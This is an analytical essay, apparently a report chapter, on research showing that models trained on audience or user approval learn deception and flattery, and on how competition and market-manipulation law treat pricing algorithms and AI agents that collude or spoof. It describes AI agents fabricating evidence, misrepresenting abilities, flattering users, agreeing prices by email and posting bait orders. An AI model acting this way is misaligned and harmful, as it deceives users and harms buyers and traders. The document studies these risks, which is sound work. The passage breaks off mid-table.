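Businesses and campaigns may want a model that gets people to choose their message over a rival's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The audience compared two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and the model learned from the winning message. In the version shown below, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

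The instructions told the models to stick to the facts. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for problems in the messages.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist language in election statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Unsupported figures in election statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
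| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Unsupported figures in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, but several of the increases are small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about nine to 13 out of 1,024. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. Llama's posts became more popular, while unsupported figures in them became less common.

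The link between success and dishonesty is also weaker than the title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from two different training methods. When El and Zou described the audience by age, education and income instead of by life story, misleading sales claims and populist language still rose. Unsupported election figures did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

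It is also unclear whether competition caused the changes. During training, each message competed against another from the same model, so a seller with no rivals could train a model the same way. The experiment mainly tests what happens when a model learns from audience choices.

### Stronger and weaker results in 2026

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. The models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and tried to persuade a juror, played by another model, to convict. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check for invented claims. The reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

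Before training, the two main models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, invented about one claim per trial when they faced a sceptical juror. After 100 training steps, they invented more than six. The juror's probability of conviction rose from 10 per cent to an average of about 96 per cent. The models also invented more claims in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

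Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's view. The reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion, so training could favour whichever was easier to find. Some of the fabrication was not deliberate. Later versions of the models were worse at recognising their own false claims, even when the researchers showed them the evidence and asked. Wei and colleagues got the best results by combining guidance on honest tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading ones. Teaching the models to spot false claims did not reliably make them more honest.

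*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises an experiment by Ying and co-authors in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. Without being retrained, the agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

Dishonest or harmful behaviour doesn't always earn more reward, however. In a ten-agent tournament in *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents competed for karma, the points that posts earn on Reddit. The three that chose harmful content least often took the top three places, and nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful choices. The two worst offenders had at least a quarter of their posts removed. This fits the other results quite well, because a reward encourages harmful behaviour only if that behaviour earns more after any penalties, and the juror in the Old Bailey trials couldn't penalise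 a lie it didn't notice.

Small models can therefore learn to deceive when deception is rewarded, and Wei and colleagues' result shows that this is not limited to the models of 2024. How much they deceive depends on the audience and what it can check. The models in these training experiments are small by 2026 standards, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in leading chatbots.

### Would real users reward it?

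Williams and colleagues chose their simulated users' preferences themselves. They admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that always turn out well. They argue that manipulation could still arise if only a small minority of real users gave ratings like those of the simulated users, because a model can learn to single them out.

There is evidence that some real users approve of replies that could undermine their own judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for replies that could distort someone's beliefs or take over their moral judgments and personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate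 or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the riskier ones higher.

These figures are limited because people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Some people may also want to be told what to do. The data show that ratings can favor potentially harmful behavior, but not how much of that behavior a model would learn from being trained on them.

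In El and Zou's study, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent. Only 38 people made those choices, so the result is less certain than 925 independent answers would be. It also doesn't show that false claims persuaded them. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and co-authors, who found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

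The closest case from a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, days after its release, because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and that this and other changes together weakened the part of the reward that had kept flattery in check. The case supports Williams and colleagues' finding that training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate users, but not their finding that a model can learn to target vulnerable users, since no one has shown that the update did this.

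Users also rate responses before some of the harm appears. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent personal messages written by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". If they had clicked thumbs-up when they received the drafts, a model trained on those clicks would have learned to write more messages like those.

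## Competition law when no one agreed to anything

A pricing program can raise prices without anyone at the firm having planned it. Whether this breaks competition law depends mostly on whether the firm agreed on anything with its rivals. In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, as well as concerted practices, in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. UK law has the same two categories. None of these rules covers tacit collusion.

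### Why the law looks for an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations across the road from each other raise their prices to the same level on the same day. The owners have broken the law if they arranged it by phone, but not if each just watched the other's sign. In a 2015 case about the price of text messages, a US appeals court said that the second kind of coordination, called tacit collusion, is not a violation of the Sherman Act "and probably shouldn't be". *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) cites the ruling.

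One reason is that courts have no good remedy for tacit collusion. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said at a conference covered by MLex (2026) that a court can't easily order a seller to choose a price "without paying attention to any of the information out there". A seller needs to know its rival's price to undercut it or match it, so an order to ignore that price would prevent price wars as well as tacit collusion. The court could set the price itself, but then it would be doing the work of a utility regulator.

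Courts also worry about punishing innocent firms. If crude oil becomes more expensive overnight, two competing filling stations will both raise their prices in the morning without any coordination. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) gives the risk of punishing such firms as one of two reasons why EU law exempts tacit collusion. The other is that tacit collusion has seldom happened in practice. US courts protect innocent firms by asking for evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that they acted independently. According to Chen, this usually means some overt communication.

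A law aimed at communication suits people quite well. Nobody can look inside a manager's head, but managers who want to coordinate usually have to talk, which leaves witnesses and emails. In the older laboratory experiments, people who couldn't communicate often colluded in pairs but rarely in groups of three. The law therefore catches much of the coordination that people can manage, and gives honest firms a rule they can follow.

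Tacit collusion may stop being rare if many firms use learning programs, because some of these programs reach high prices while communicating only through the prices themselves. A court would still have to distinguish coordination from firms reacting to the same costs, and decide what to order the firms to do.

### Software that carries out a human cartel

The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke described four ways pricing software could lead to collusion, and competition authorities still use their list. In the simplest, people agree to fix prices and use software to do it.

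In 2016, the UK's CMA dealt with a case in which two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon. Each set its repricing software to undercut everyone else. When the software failed, staff complained by email. "Presume your software is broken, so had to remove you from ignore list," one of them wrote, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* (2026).

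The software's owners clearly chose its setting for an illegal purpose, and the software followed that setting without learning anything. The case was therefore as straightforward as if they had changed the prices by hand.

Collusion might be harder to prove today. Goodwin describes AI tools that scan outgoing emails for language that could become evidence in a competition case and suggest safer wording. Honest firms can use them to avoid misunderstandings, but a cartel could use them to leave less evidence. A law that depends on evidence of communication is vulnerable to such tools even when the collusion is entirely human.

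### Sharing a pricing provider

Competitors can also coordinate through a supplier they have in common. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub.

*Eturas*, a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a Lithuanian booking platform used by many travel agencies. The platform messaged the agencies about a cap on discounts and built the cap into its software. The court ruled that an authority can infer that an agency took part if objective evidence shows that it knew about the cap and the agency did nothing to distance itself. The agency can rebut this by showing that it objected publicly or systematically gave discounts above the cap.

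People at the platform clearly intended the cap. The agencies may have done no more than read a message and carry on, so very little human conduct can amount to a concerted practice under EU law. But awareness is required, so an agency that never learned of the cap would not be liable merely for using the platform.

Brambilla treats *Eturas* as an example of predictable pricing, the third of Ezrachi and Stucke's situations, because each agency could predict from the cap roughly what the others would do. The case seems closer to the hub-and-spoke situation, since a single platform imposed the cap on everyone. The hub can also be liable. In *AC-Treuhand*, the same court held a consultancy responsible for helping to organise a cartel, although it did not sell the cartel's products.

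In the best-known American case, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that the software relied on confidential information from competing landlords and included features that limited rent cuts. REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* reports that the plaintiffs also accused RealPage of hosting meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information. If this is true, people intended much of the coordination. The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025, so the department's claims against the company did not go to trial.

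Under the settlement, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data when its software recommends a rent. It may train its models only on such data that are at least 12 months old, and it may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state, as National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts. A court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

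These terms cover shared information rather than learning. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners would satisfy the limits on data without changes, because each used only its own profits and the prices both sellers had openly charged.

The plaintiffs in *Gibson v. Cendyn* had a weaker case. They sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed Cendyn's pricing software. They claimed first that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. Their second claim was that the separate licences, taken together, had raised room prices. A district court dismissed both claims, and the plaintiffs dropped the first on appeal, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing*.

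The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the plaintiffs in August 2025. It held that hotels do not break the law by independently deciding to use the same tool, even if prices rise. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) criticised the judges for requiring proof that the licences caused a restraint on competition.

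The hotels' managers chose the software deliberately and presumably hoped to earn more with it. But no court found that they intended to coordinate, and by the appeal the plaintiffs no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed to.

Goodwin thinks legal risk in the US depends in practice on what the software does with confidential data. A program that combines current data from several competitors to set each one's price is risky. One that keeps each client's data separate and gives recommendations the client can ignore is much safer. By this test, two independent learners are also on the safe side.

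### Rules that rivals can predict

A firm can also soften competition by making its own reactions obvious. Shell did this in Germany when it promised to match nearby stations' prices, and Amazon sellers do it when they switch on a reset that regularly raises their price. Competitors don't have to contact each other or use the same supplier.

No leading case has found that such rules alone broke the law. Apart from *Eturas*, Brambilla's nearest example is a 2022 Italian investigation into unusually similar air fares to Sicily, where the authority thought algorithms might have helped keep prices up. In the UK, the CMA can use the ban on anticompetitive agreements against predictable pricing only if the pricing amounts to an agreement or concerted practice.

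People choose these rules, some of them because they want rivals to stop cutting prices. These people intend to raise prices, but intending for a rival to follow is not the same as agreeing with it. An Amazon seller who turns on the reset to end a price war has a clearer anticompetitive purpose than either of Harrington's imagined managers, but still probably breaks no law.

### Programs that learn by themselves

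In the last of the four situations, firms independently set their programs to pursue profit, and the programs learn to keep prices up. There is no known decision against purely autonomous collusion. Brambilla found no case in which an EU or national authority had punished it. In its March 2026 statement, the CMA also treats such collusion as a possibility.

Existing law offers little basis for such a decision. Goodwin says Article 101 "finds no purchase" when programs reach high prices without any agreement or awareness among people. But Nazzini and Henderson, in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"*, leave open whether the conduct is lawful, because scholars disagree about how far the current rules extend.

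If one of Harrington's managers worked out why profits had risen and kept the program for that reason, the legal answer would probably stay the same. A manager who personally watched a rival's price and chose not to undercut it would know just as much and would still be acting lawfully. Knowledge matters more when there is an arrangement to join, such as the discount cap in *Eturas*.

The legal position is different for agents that can write to each other. The vending machine agents agreed on prices by email, but it is unclear whether that would count as an agreement between the firms that owned them. Adam Cella, a lawyer for the US House Judiciary Committee, told the MLex conference that programs that learn to collude and talk to each other would be "a sticky situation" for the law on agreements.

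### When a program's conduct is the firm's

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements (those between competitors) compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction or control. A firm therefore can't escape liability for illegal pricing by saying that its software chose the price.

On that view, a company whose agent emails a competitor and agrees to sell water for at least $2.15 would have a weak defence in Europe, even if nobody at the company read the email. The company gave the agent its task, its mailbox and the power to set prices. It might reply that the agent was more like an independent contractor. In *VM Remonts*, another 2016 case, the Court of Justice held that a company can be liable for an outside provider's collusion if it directed the provider, or if it knew of the rivals' aims and meant to contribute.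 It can also be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. Now that the vending machine games have been published, a company that gave a similar agent the same freedom would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen a cartel.

No comparable US ruling on AI agents has settled the matter. Chen cites Asil and Wollmann, who argue that a language model could itself have the criminal intent to collude. Courts may not need to find such intent in the model, since companies can already be liable for what employees do in the course of their work.

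Treating a pricing program like an employee makes its conduct the firm's own, but this is much less useful for establishing liability when the programs learn without communicating with each other. There may be no infringement to attribute to the firm, because a firm is allowed to watch a rival's prices and respond to them. Two human pricing managers who did exactly what Calvano and colleagues' programs did, without contacting each other, would not have broken Article 101.

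The OECD suggests looking at whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented its program's behaviour. Authorities would examine how the firm designed and supervised the program instead of looking for evidence that somebody meant to collude. This suits learning software better than a test of intent does, and it gives firms a reason to check what they are using. But the approach would still need a rule that makes the outcome unlawful, because the law now allows a firm to raise its price even when it foresees that others may raise theirs in response.

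### What authorities can do without an agreement

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can open a market investigation, which examines how well a whole market works rather than whether a particular firm broke the law. The CMA says this may allow it to fix problems caused by coordination without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding or, if they did, whether it was tacit or explicit.

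In 2014 the CMA's predecessor, the Competition Commission, used this power against coordination among Britain's largest cement producers. It ordered one of them to sell a plant, and it restricted both the publication of sales data and the standard letters producers used to announce price rises. It did not have to name a fair price for cement to do this, so Posner's remedy problem is less severe when an authority can change the conditions that make coordination easy.

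Such an investigation could cover two independent learners, and it is the clearest existing tool for doing so. But it is slow, and its remedies apply only to future conduct. The firms pay no fines for an infringement, because the authority hasn't found one, and customers who have already overpaid get nothing back. That seems reasonable if nobody did anything wrong, but it gives a firm little reason to check its software before anyone complains.

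The CMA uses its usual powers against ordinary collusion through software. It can fine firms up to 10 per cent of annual turnover and pay informants up to £250,000. Its leniency policy, which rewards cartel members that confess, now covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. In February 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared such information through a hotel data service. Informants are less likely to help when algorithms learn to collude on their own, because there may be no one who knows about the collusion.

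French officials see less urgency. Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an opinion on AI agents published in July, discusses agents that might one day negotiate prices for both buyers and sellers. Several companies told the authority that sellers' agents could coordinate tacitly, especially if the market had only a few different agents. The authority concluded that agents could not yet negotiate or act independently enough for algorithmic cartels to be a realistic concern. It recommends fully applying existing rules before writing new ones, starting with guidance if more is needed, and making any new law at EU level.

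This is a sensible judgment about shopping agents, which were not yet available in France. It is less reassuring for sellers' pricing software, since Fish and colleagues' language models kept prices high without negotiating with anyone. The authority also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. Many competing sellers may therefore use agents from the same few companies. Lee's experiment suggests that even using agents from different companies might not keep prices down, since Gemini and Claude reached the highest profit gain when they were in the same market.

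### California and New York

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, amended the state's general competition law to make it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The definition, quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, covers any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. Alston & Bird (2025) point out that this includes public data. The law separately prohibits forcing someone to adopt a price that such an algorithm recommends.

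The law doesn't cover two sellers with separately built learners, because they don't share an algorithm. If two sellers use the same language model, and each gives it the other's advertised prices and asks what to charge, the model plausibly meets the law's wide definition of a common pricing algorithm. But using it is still legal if there is no conspiracy or coercion.

California lawmakers dropped an early aim of prohibiting algorithms that use competitors' confidential data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). That ban would not have covered learning agents that need only public prices. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* argues that the final law may not prohibit anything that was previously legal, because it still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

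The larger change may be procedural. In federal court, plaintiffs generally need to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action for a case to proceed. California no longer requires this. Tenants or shoppers who suspect a conspiracy could more easily reach the stage where a firm must hand over its internal records, which might show what its software was doing. They would still have to prove the conspiracy to win.

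Honest firms become more exposed to lawsuits. A small shop that buys an ordinary repricing tool and lets it read rivals' public prices is using a common pricing algorithm, even if it only wants to undercut them. It may have to keep records of why it chose the tool and pay lawyers to defend a case that a federal judge would have dismissed. Supporters can answer that the shop has broken no law unless it conspired or coerced someone, and that plaintiffs can't be expected to know how a secret program works before they sue.

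In *AB 325 and SB 763*, Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith contrast California's general approach with New York's A1417B, which covers only residential rents. The New York law targets software that collects rents or lease details from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations can be liable, so tenants don't need evidence that landlords met.

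That makes it stronger than California's law against a shared provider, but it is not aimed at landlords whose separate programs learn from each other's advertised rents, and it does not cover petrol or posters. It could even push large landlords to build their own software, which might be the kind of independent learner that the law doesn't cover. Small landlords can't afford to build their own, so they would lose a convenient service, including any advice to lower the rent on an empty flat.

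Elizabeth Odette, who leads a task force of state competition enforcers, told the MLex conference that rules for specific industries have worked better than general ones. Odette also said that some draft laws do not define algorithmic pricing properly. This is a good argument for New York's narrower approach in markets where officials have already found a problem. That approach is less helpful against learning software, which may first cause problems in a market that nobody has thought to regulate.

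### Prohibiting certain pricing algorithms

When people collude, their strategy is in their minds, so courts have to infer it from what they said to each other. A program's strategy is in its code or learned policy, where an investigator can read or at least test it. Harrington therefore proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as a reward-punishment scheme, whether or not anyone communicated.

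Researchers would first have to identify which features of pricing programs to ban. Harrington suggests training pricing programs in simulated markets, comparing the policies that produce high prices with those that don't, and then checking whether a ban on the suspicious features would also stop programs from pricing efficiently. An authority could then give a suspect program artificial price histories and see how it responds, much as Calvano and colleagues did when they forced a price cut.

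This proposal would apply directly to two independent learners if they had learned to punish price cuts. It would also give a firm a way to comply, because the firm could run the same tests before using the program and regularly afterwards.

A test for punishment would miss learners that keep prices high in other ways. Frick's agents that ignored their rivals would pass it, and so might the language models that opened with high prices and then stopped reacting. Harrington could reply that these sellers are not colluding, but their customers would still pay high prices.

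The main risk to lawful firms would be false alarms. Arslan and colleagues showed that an ordinary competitive response to a rival's price cut can look like punishment. Posner also doubts that enforcers can easily separate reasonable pricing programs from those that respond to other firms' prices.

Even a fairly accurate test could flag many innocent firms if collusion is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 pricing programs collude, and a test flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 95 programs correctly and 495 wrongly, so about five out of six flags would be false. An authority could use such a test to decide where to look more closely, but a ban with automatic penalties would need a much more accurate one.

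The programs have also become harder to inspect since Harrington made the proposal. An investigator can list every response in a Q-table with 225 situations, but a language model may respond differently if its owner changes one sentence of the instructions, and the notes it writes are not a reliable guide to its prices. Investigators can still test it, but the number of situations to test has no obvious limit.

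Chen argues that regulators should examine how a pricing system is built instead of looking for a machine version of human collusion. The relevant features include what data the system uses, how firmly it commits a seller to a strategy and whether a third party supplies it. Rules about data and design could then apply without anyone deciding whether the program had colluded.

A limit on data could work on independent learners if it stopped them from seeing each other's prices, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Hiding a rival's price usually made language models more competitive, but Arslan and colleagues' Q-learners kept prices up without seeing each other's. Such a limit would also be awkward to enforce, since shops have to show their prices to customers, and it would prevent sellers from deliberately undercutting competitors.

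### Liability for the effect on prices

The most far-reaching option is to hold firms liable if their programs keep prices above the competitive level for long enough, regardless of what anyone intended or how the programs did it. This would cover two programs that learned independently, including those that charge high prices because they never learned to undercut.

Liability without proof of intent is appealing because buyers are worse off whether or not anyone meant to collude. The OECD notes that French and German officials suggested in 2019 that intent may matter less when the harm doesn't depend on it. Brambilla considers several ways to assign liability, such as holding developers strictly liable for a defective product or making developers and users jointly responsible. Strict liability for developers would at least fall on the people best able to change the software, though they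 would presumably pass some of the cost on to every seller who buys it.

But a court would first need to know the competitive price. That price can be well above cost, so a court that used cost as its benchmark would punish sellers who were competing normally. Researchers have an easier task because they write the demand formula themselves, yet Keppo and colleagues still used the wrong competitive price for their larger markets. At German petrol stations, margins rose more after a change in fuel-price rules than the software was estimated to have raised them. A judge would have to separate such causes for every week and every station in dispute.

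It also wouldn't always be clear which firm should pay. In the example by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, prices stay high even though one of the two sellers only learns the best response to the other's random prices. If a court fined both sellers, the learner could avoid the fine only by charging less than its most profitable price. The court would then come close to regulating prices, which judges were trying to avoid when they decided that tacit collusion was legal.

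Nazzini and Henderson warn that heavy-handed rules could do more harm than good, because pricing software also reduces waste and helps firms respond to demand. They cite a model by O'Connor and Wilson in which better predictions of demand could help or hurt buyers. Better predictions help a cartel by making it easier for firms to tell a rival's secret price cut from a drop in demand. But they also make it easier for firms to see when cheating would be profitable, which can force the cartel to settle for lower prices. A firm facing liability for any high price might give up its forecasting software even if it was helping customers.

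Market effects are therefore a better reason to investigate firms than to fine them. An authority with powers like the CMA's could investigate persistently high prices, identify their cause, and order changes without having to find a firm guilty of something its managers neither did nor knew about. Neither the Sherman Act's rule on agreements nor Article 101 provides for this kind of intervention.

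## Market manipulation law when no one meant to deceive

A single trader can break the law on market manipulation, so the lack of an agreement, which protects independent pricing programs, doesn't protect a trading agent that learns to spoof. US commodities law is still difficult to apply to such an agent because it defines spoofing by the trader's intent. EU law also covers orders that mislead other traders, whatever the reason for placing them.

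Suppose a firm trains an agent to trade oil futures and rewards it only for profit. The agent learns to buy some contracts, post large orders to buy more, sell its holdings once the price has risen, and cancel the large orders, much as Byrd's agent did with simulated shares. Nobody at the firm wanted this or has looked at the orders yet.

### The US test: intent to cancel

One section of the US Commodity Exchange Act, reproduced in Cadwalader's *CME and ICE Disruptive Trading Practices Rules Summary Chart* (2015), prohibits three disruptive practices. It defines spoofing, one of the three, as making a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before execution. In its guidance on the section, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013) applies a different test of the trader's state of mind to each practice.

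| Practice | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| Buying above the lowest price on offer, or selling below the highest bid | None |
| Disrupting trading in the closing period, when the exchange works out the settlement price | Intent or recklessness |
| Spoofing | "some degree of intent, or scienter, beyond recklessness" |

Accidental, negligent, or even reckless trading does not count as spoofing. The CFTC defines recklessness as a departure from ordinary care so extreme that it is very hard to believe the trader didn't know what they were doing.

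On this reading, the firm in the example has probably not spoofed, because its developer never intended to cancel any orders. The agent reliably cancels its large orders, but the prohibition applies to persons, not to programs. Byrd cautiously reads the guidance the same way and adds that a human trader could hardly spoof by accident. That helps explain why intent has been a workable test until now.

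If a manager checks the trading records, sees that the agent always sells and then cancels its large orders, and leaves it running, a prosecutor could argue that the manager now intends the cancellations. Knowledge matters more under manipulation law than it does for Harrington's managers under competition law.

The definition also requires an intent to cancel rather than an intent to deceive. Some commenters on the draft guidance wanted the CFTC to require both, but it required only the intent to cancel and made an exception for cancellations that are part of a good-faith attempt to trade. Some misleading conduct therefore falls outside the definition. Cartea and colleagues' trader sometimes profits from a large order that it would prefer to have filled, and the pump-and-dump programs complete every trade.

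Other rules cover some cases in which no one meant to deceive. A CFTC rule from 2011 prohibits using manipulative devices either deliberately or recklessly. It might apply to a firm that saw its agent post bait orders in tests and released it anyway, but it is much less likely to apply to a firm that was merely careless.

### The EU test: misleading signals

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, defines manipulation in Article 12 to include placing an order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. The definition also covers orders that hold a price at an "abnormal or artificial level". The article expressly includes algorithmic trading and the cancellation of orders.

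Neither passage mentions intent. The omission looks deliberate, because other parts of the same article do mention what the person knew. For instance, someone who spreads false information about a share is liable only if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false.

The firm in the example has therefore probably manipulated the market, because its large orders made demand look greater than it was. It has a defence if it can establish that it had legitimate reasons for the orders and that they followed an accepted market practice, meaning one that a regulator has formally recognised. The fact that the software learned the strategy by itself does not give the firm a legitimate reason for posting orders for contracts it was never going to buy.

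The word "false" may still make intent matter, because a large order from someone who really wants to buy also moves the price without being false. A human trader's intent distinguishes a real order from a false one. An investigator can judge an agent's order without deciding whether a program can want things, by checking what the agent's policy does when someone is about to accept the order. If the agent withdraws the order every time, the demand wasn't real.

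An annex to the European Union regulation lists indicators of manipulation, such as orders that change the visible order book and are cancelled before anyone can accept them, but these indicators are not proof in themselves.

The two systems are closer on criminal punishment. EU law requires member states to criminalize manipulation only when it is both serious and intentional. The broader test matters mainly for fines and other administrative penalties.

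Applied to agents like those in the trading experiments, the two tests give roughly these results:

| What the agent does | US spoofing definition | EU Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts bait orders, and nobody at the firm knows | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Posts bait orders, and a manager knows and leaves it running | Arguably covered | Probably covered |
| Posts a misleading large order that it would like to fill | Not covered | Possibly covered |
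| Pushes the price up with real purchases, then sells | Not covered | Possibly covered, as an artificial price or an attempt to start a trend |
| Trades cautiously, as its rivals have also learned to do | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The last row describes the agents that Dou and colleagues studied, which don't post any false orders. Article 12 covers people who collaborate to dominate supply or demand, but these agents have no contact with each other and dominate neither. Tacit collusion between trading agents could therefore fall outside the Market Abuse Regulation as well as competition law.

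The EU test catches more harmful conduct but is also harder on honest traders. The futures industry's trade association, commenting on the CFTC's draft, pointed out that some traders order more than they need, to be sure of covering a risk, and cancel the rest once they have enough. Under the US definition, such a trader can answer that the whole order was genuine when it was placed, whereas the argument under the EU test would be about how the order looked to everyone else.

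### Responsibility without a guilty mind

Courts and regulators have long had to infer traders' intent from their trading. The CFTC looks at the market context and the pattern of a person's trading, including how often their orders fill, and says a single instance can be enough. If a trader places 1,000 small sell orders and 1,000 large buy orders, and 400 of the small ones fill but only two of the large ones, it would be hard to believe the trader wanted to buy.

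Software can make intent easier to prove if a person designed the strategy. In *United States v. Coscia*, the first criminal conviction under the spoofing provision, the programmer testified about what the trader Michael Coscia had asked the software to do. A developer who asks a learning agent only for profit leaves no such evidence. Fill rates would show that the agent reliably withdraws its large orders, but not that anyone planned it.

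In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. The law would then attribute that conduct to people or firms, without making the system a legal person. For spoofing, this could connect the agent's consistent cancellations to the firm that deployed it.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that today's AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intention could shield anyone who uses them from liability. They propose two substitutes. The law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. And where it would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, it could instead require the people who designed, maintained and deployed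 the program to have acted reasonably.

Under the presumption, the law would treat the agent as intending to cancel its large orders because it nearly always does so, and the firm would be responsible as if for someone acting on its behalf. The reasonableness standard would give the firm more of a defence. It could avoid liability by showing that it had tested the agent for spoofing, watched its orders and acted on any warning signs.

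Ayres and Balkin also think that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. The principle is persuasive, but their own proposal would sometimes raise the duty. In the US, a firm would not be guilty of spoofing if its human trader carelessly placed misleading orders, but under the proposal it could be guilty if it had carelessly trained a program that placed them.

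They defend the difference by looking at why the law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind. One reason is that people who fear punishment may also avoid lawful and valuable conduct. For example, someone afraid of being sued for defamation may not publish a true story. This reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't fear punishment.

The firm that runs the program may well be afraid, though. A market maker cancels many orders for honest reasons as prices change. If each cancellation could later count against it, it might offer to trade less often, which would make trading more expensive for everyone else. Ayres and Balkin don't address this problem because they apply their proposal to defamation and copyright rather than trading. The effect would depend largely on whether courts accepted good testing and monitoring as reasonable care.

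A duty to supervise avoids the question of intent. CFTC rules already require registered firms to supervise diligently how their employees and agents handle trading accounts, and a firm can break this rule even if nobody has proved spoofing. This duty fits the example well because the firm's real failure was giving a program access to the market and never checking what it was doing. But the penalty is only for poor supervision, so it may seem mild to the traders who lost money.

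Those traders could try suing for negligence. The firm would probably reply that it could not have foreseen what the agent would learn. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that developers shouldn't escape liability just because the particular route to the harm was new or obscure. This seems right for spoofing. Byrd published in 2022, so a firm that now trains an agent on profit alone and lets it post and cancel orders has had fair warning. Even so, US courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages to strangers who have lost only money.

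### Whether opaque learning weakens deterrence

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, argue that self-learning trading programs could make existing law much less effective. Market abuse rules rely on traditional concepts such as intent and causation. They argue that these concepts may become unworkable if neither the developer nor the user can fully understand or predict what a program does, and that firms would then have less reason to fear punishment.

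Causation is a problem even where the law doesn't require intent. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, points out that trading programs constantly react to each other, so it can be hard to say which one caused a price movement. Several firms may each have contributed a little.

Some invented numbers show how much these problems could matter. Suppose manipulation earns a firm €1 million, and the fine is €10 million.

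| Situation | Chance of a fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
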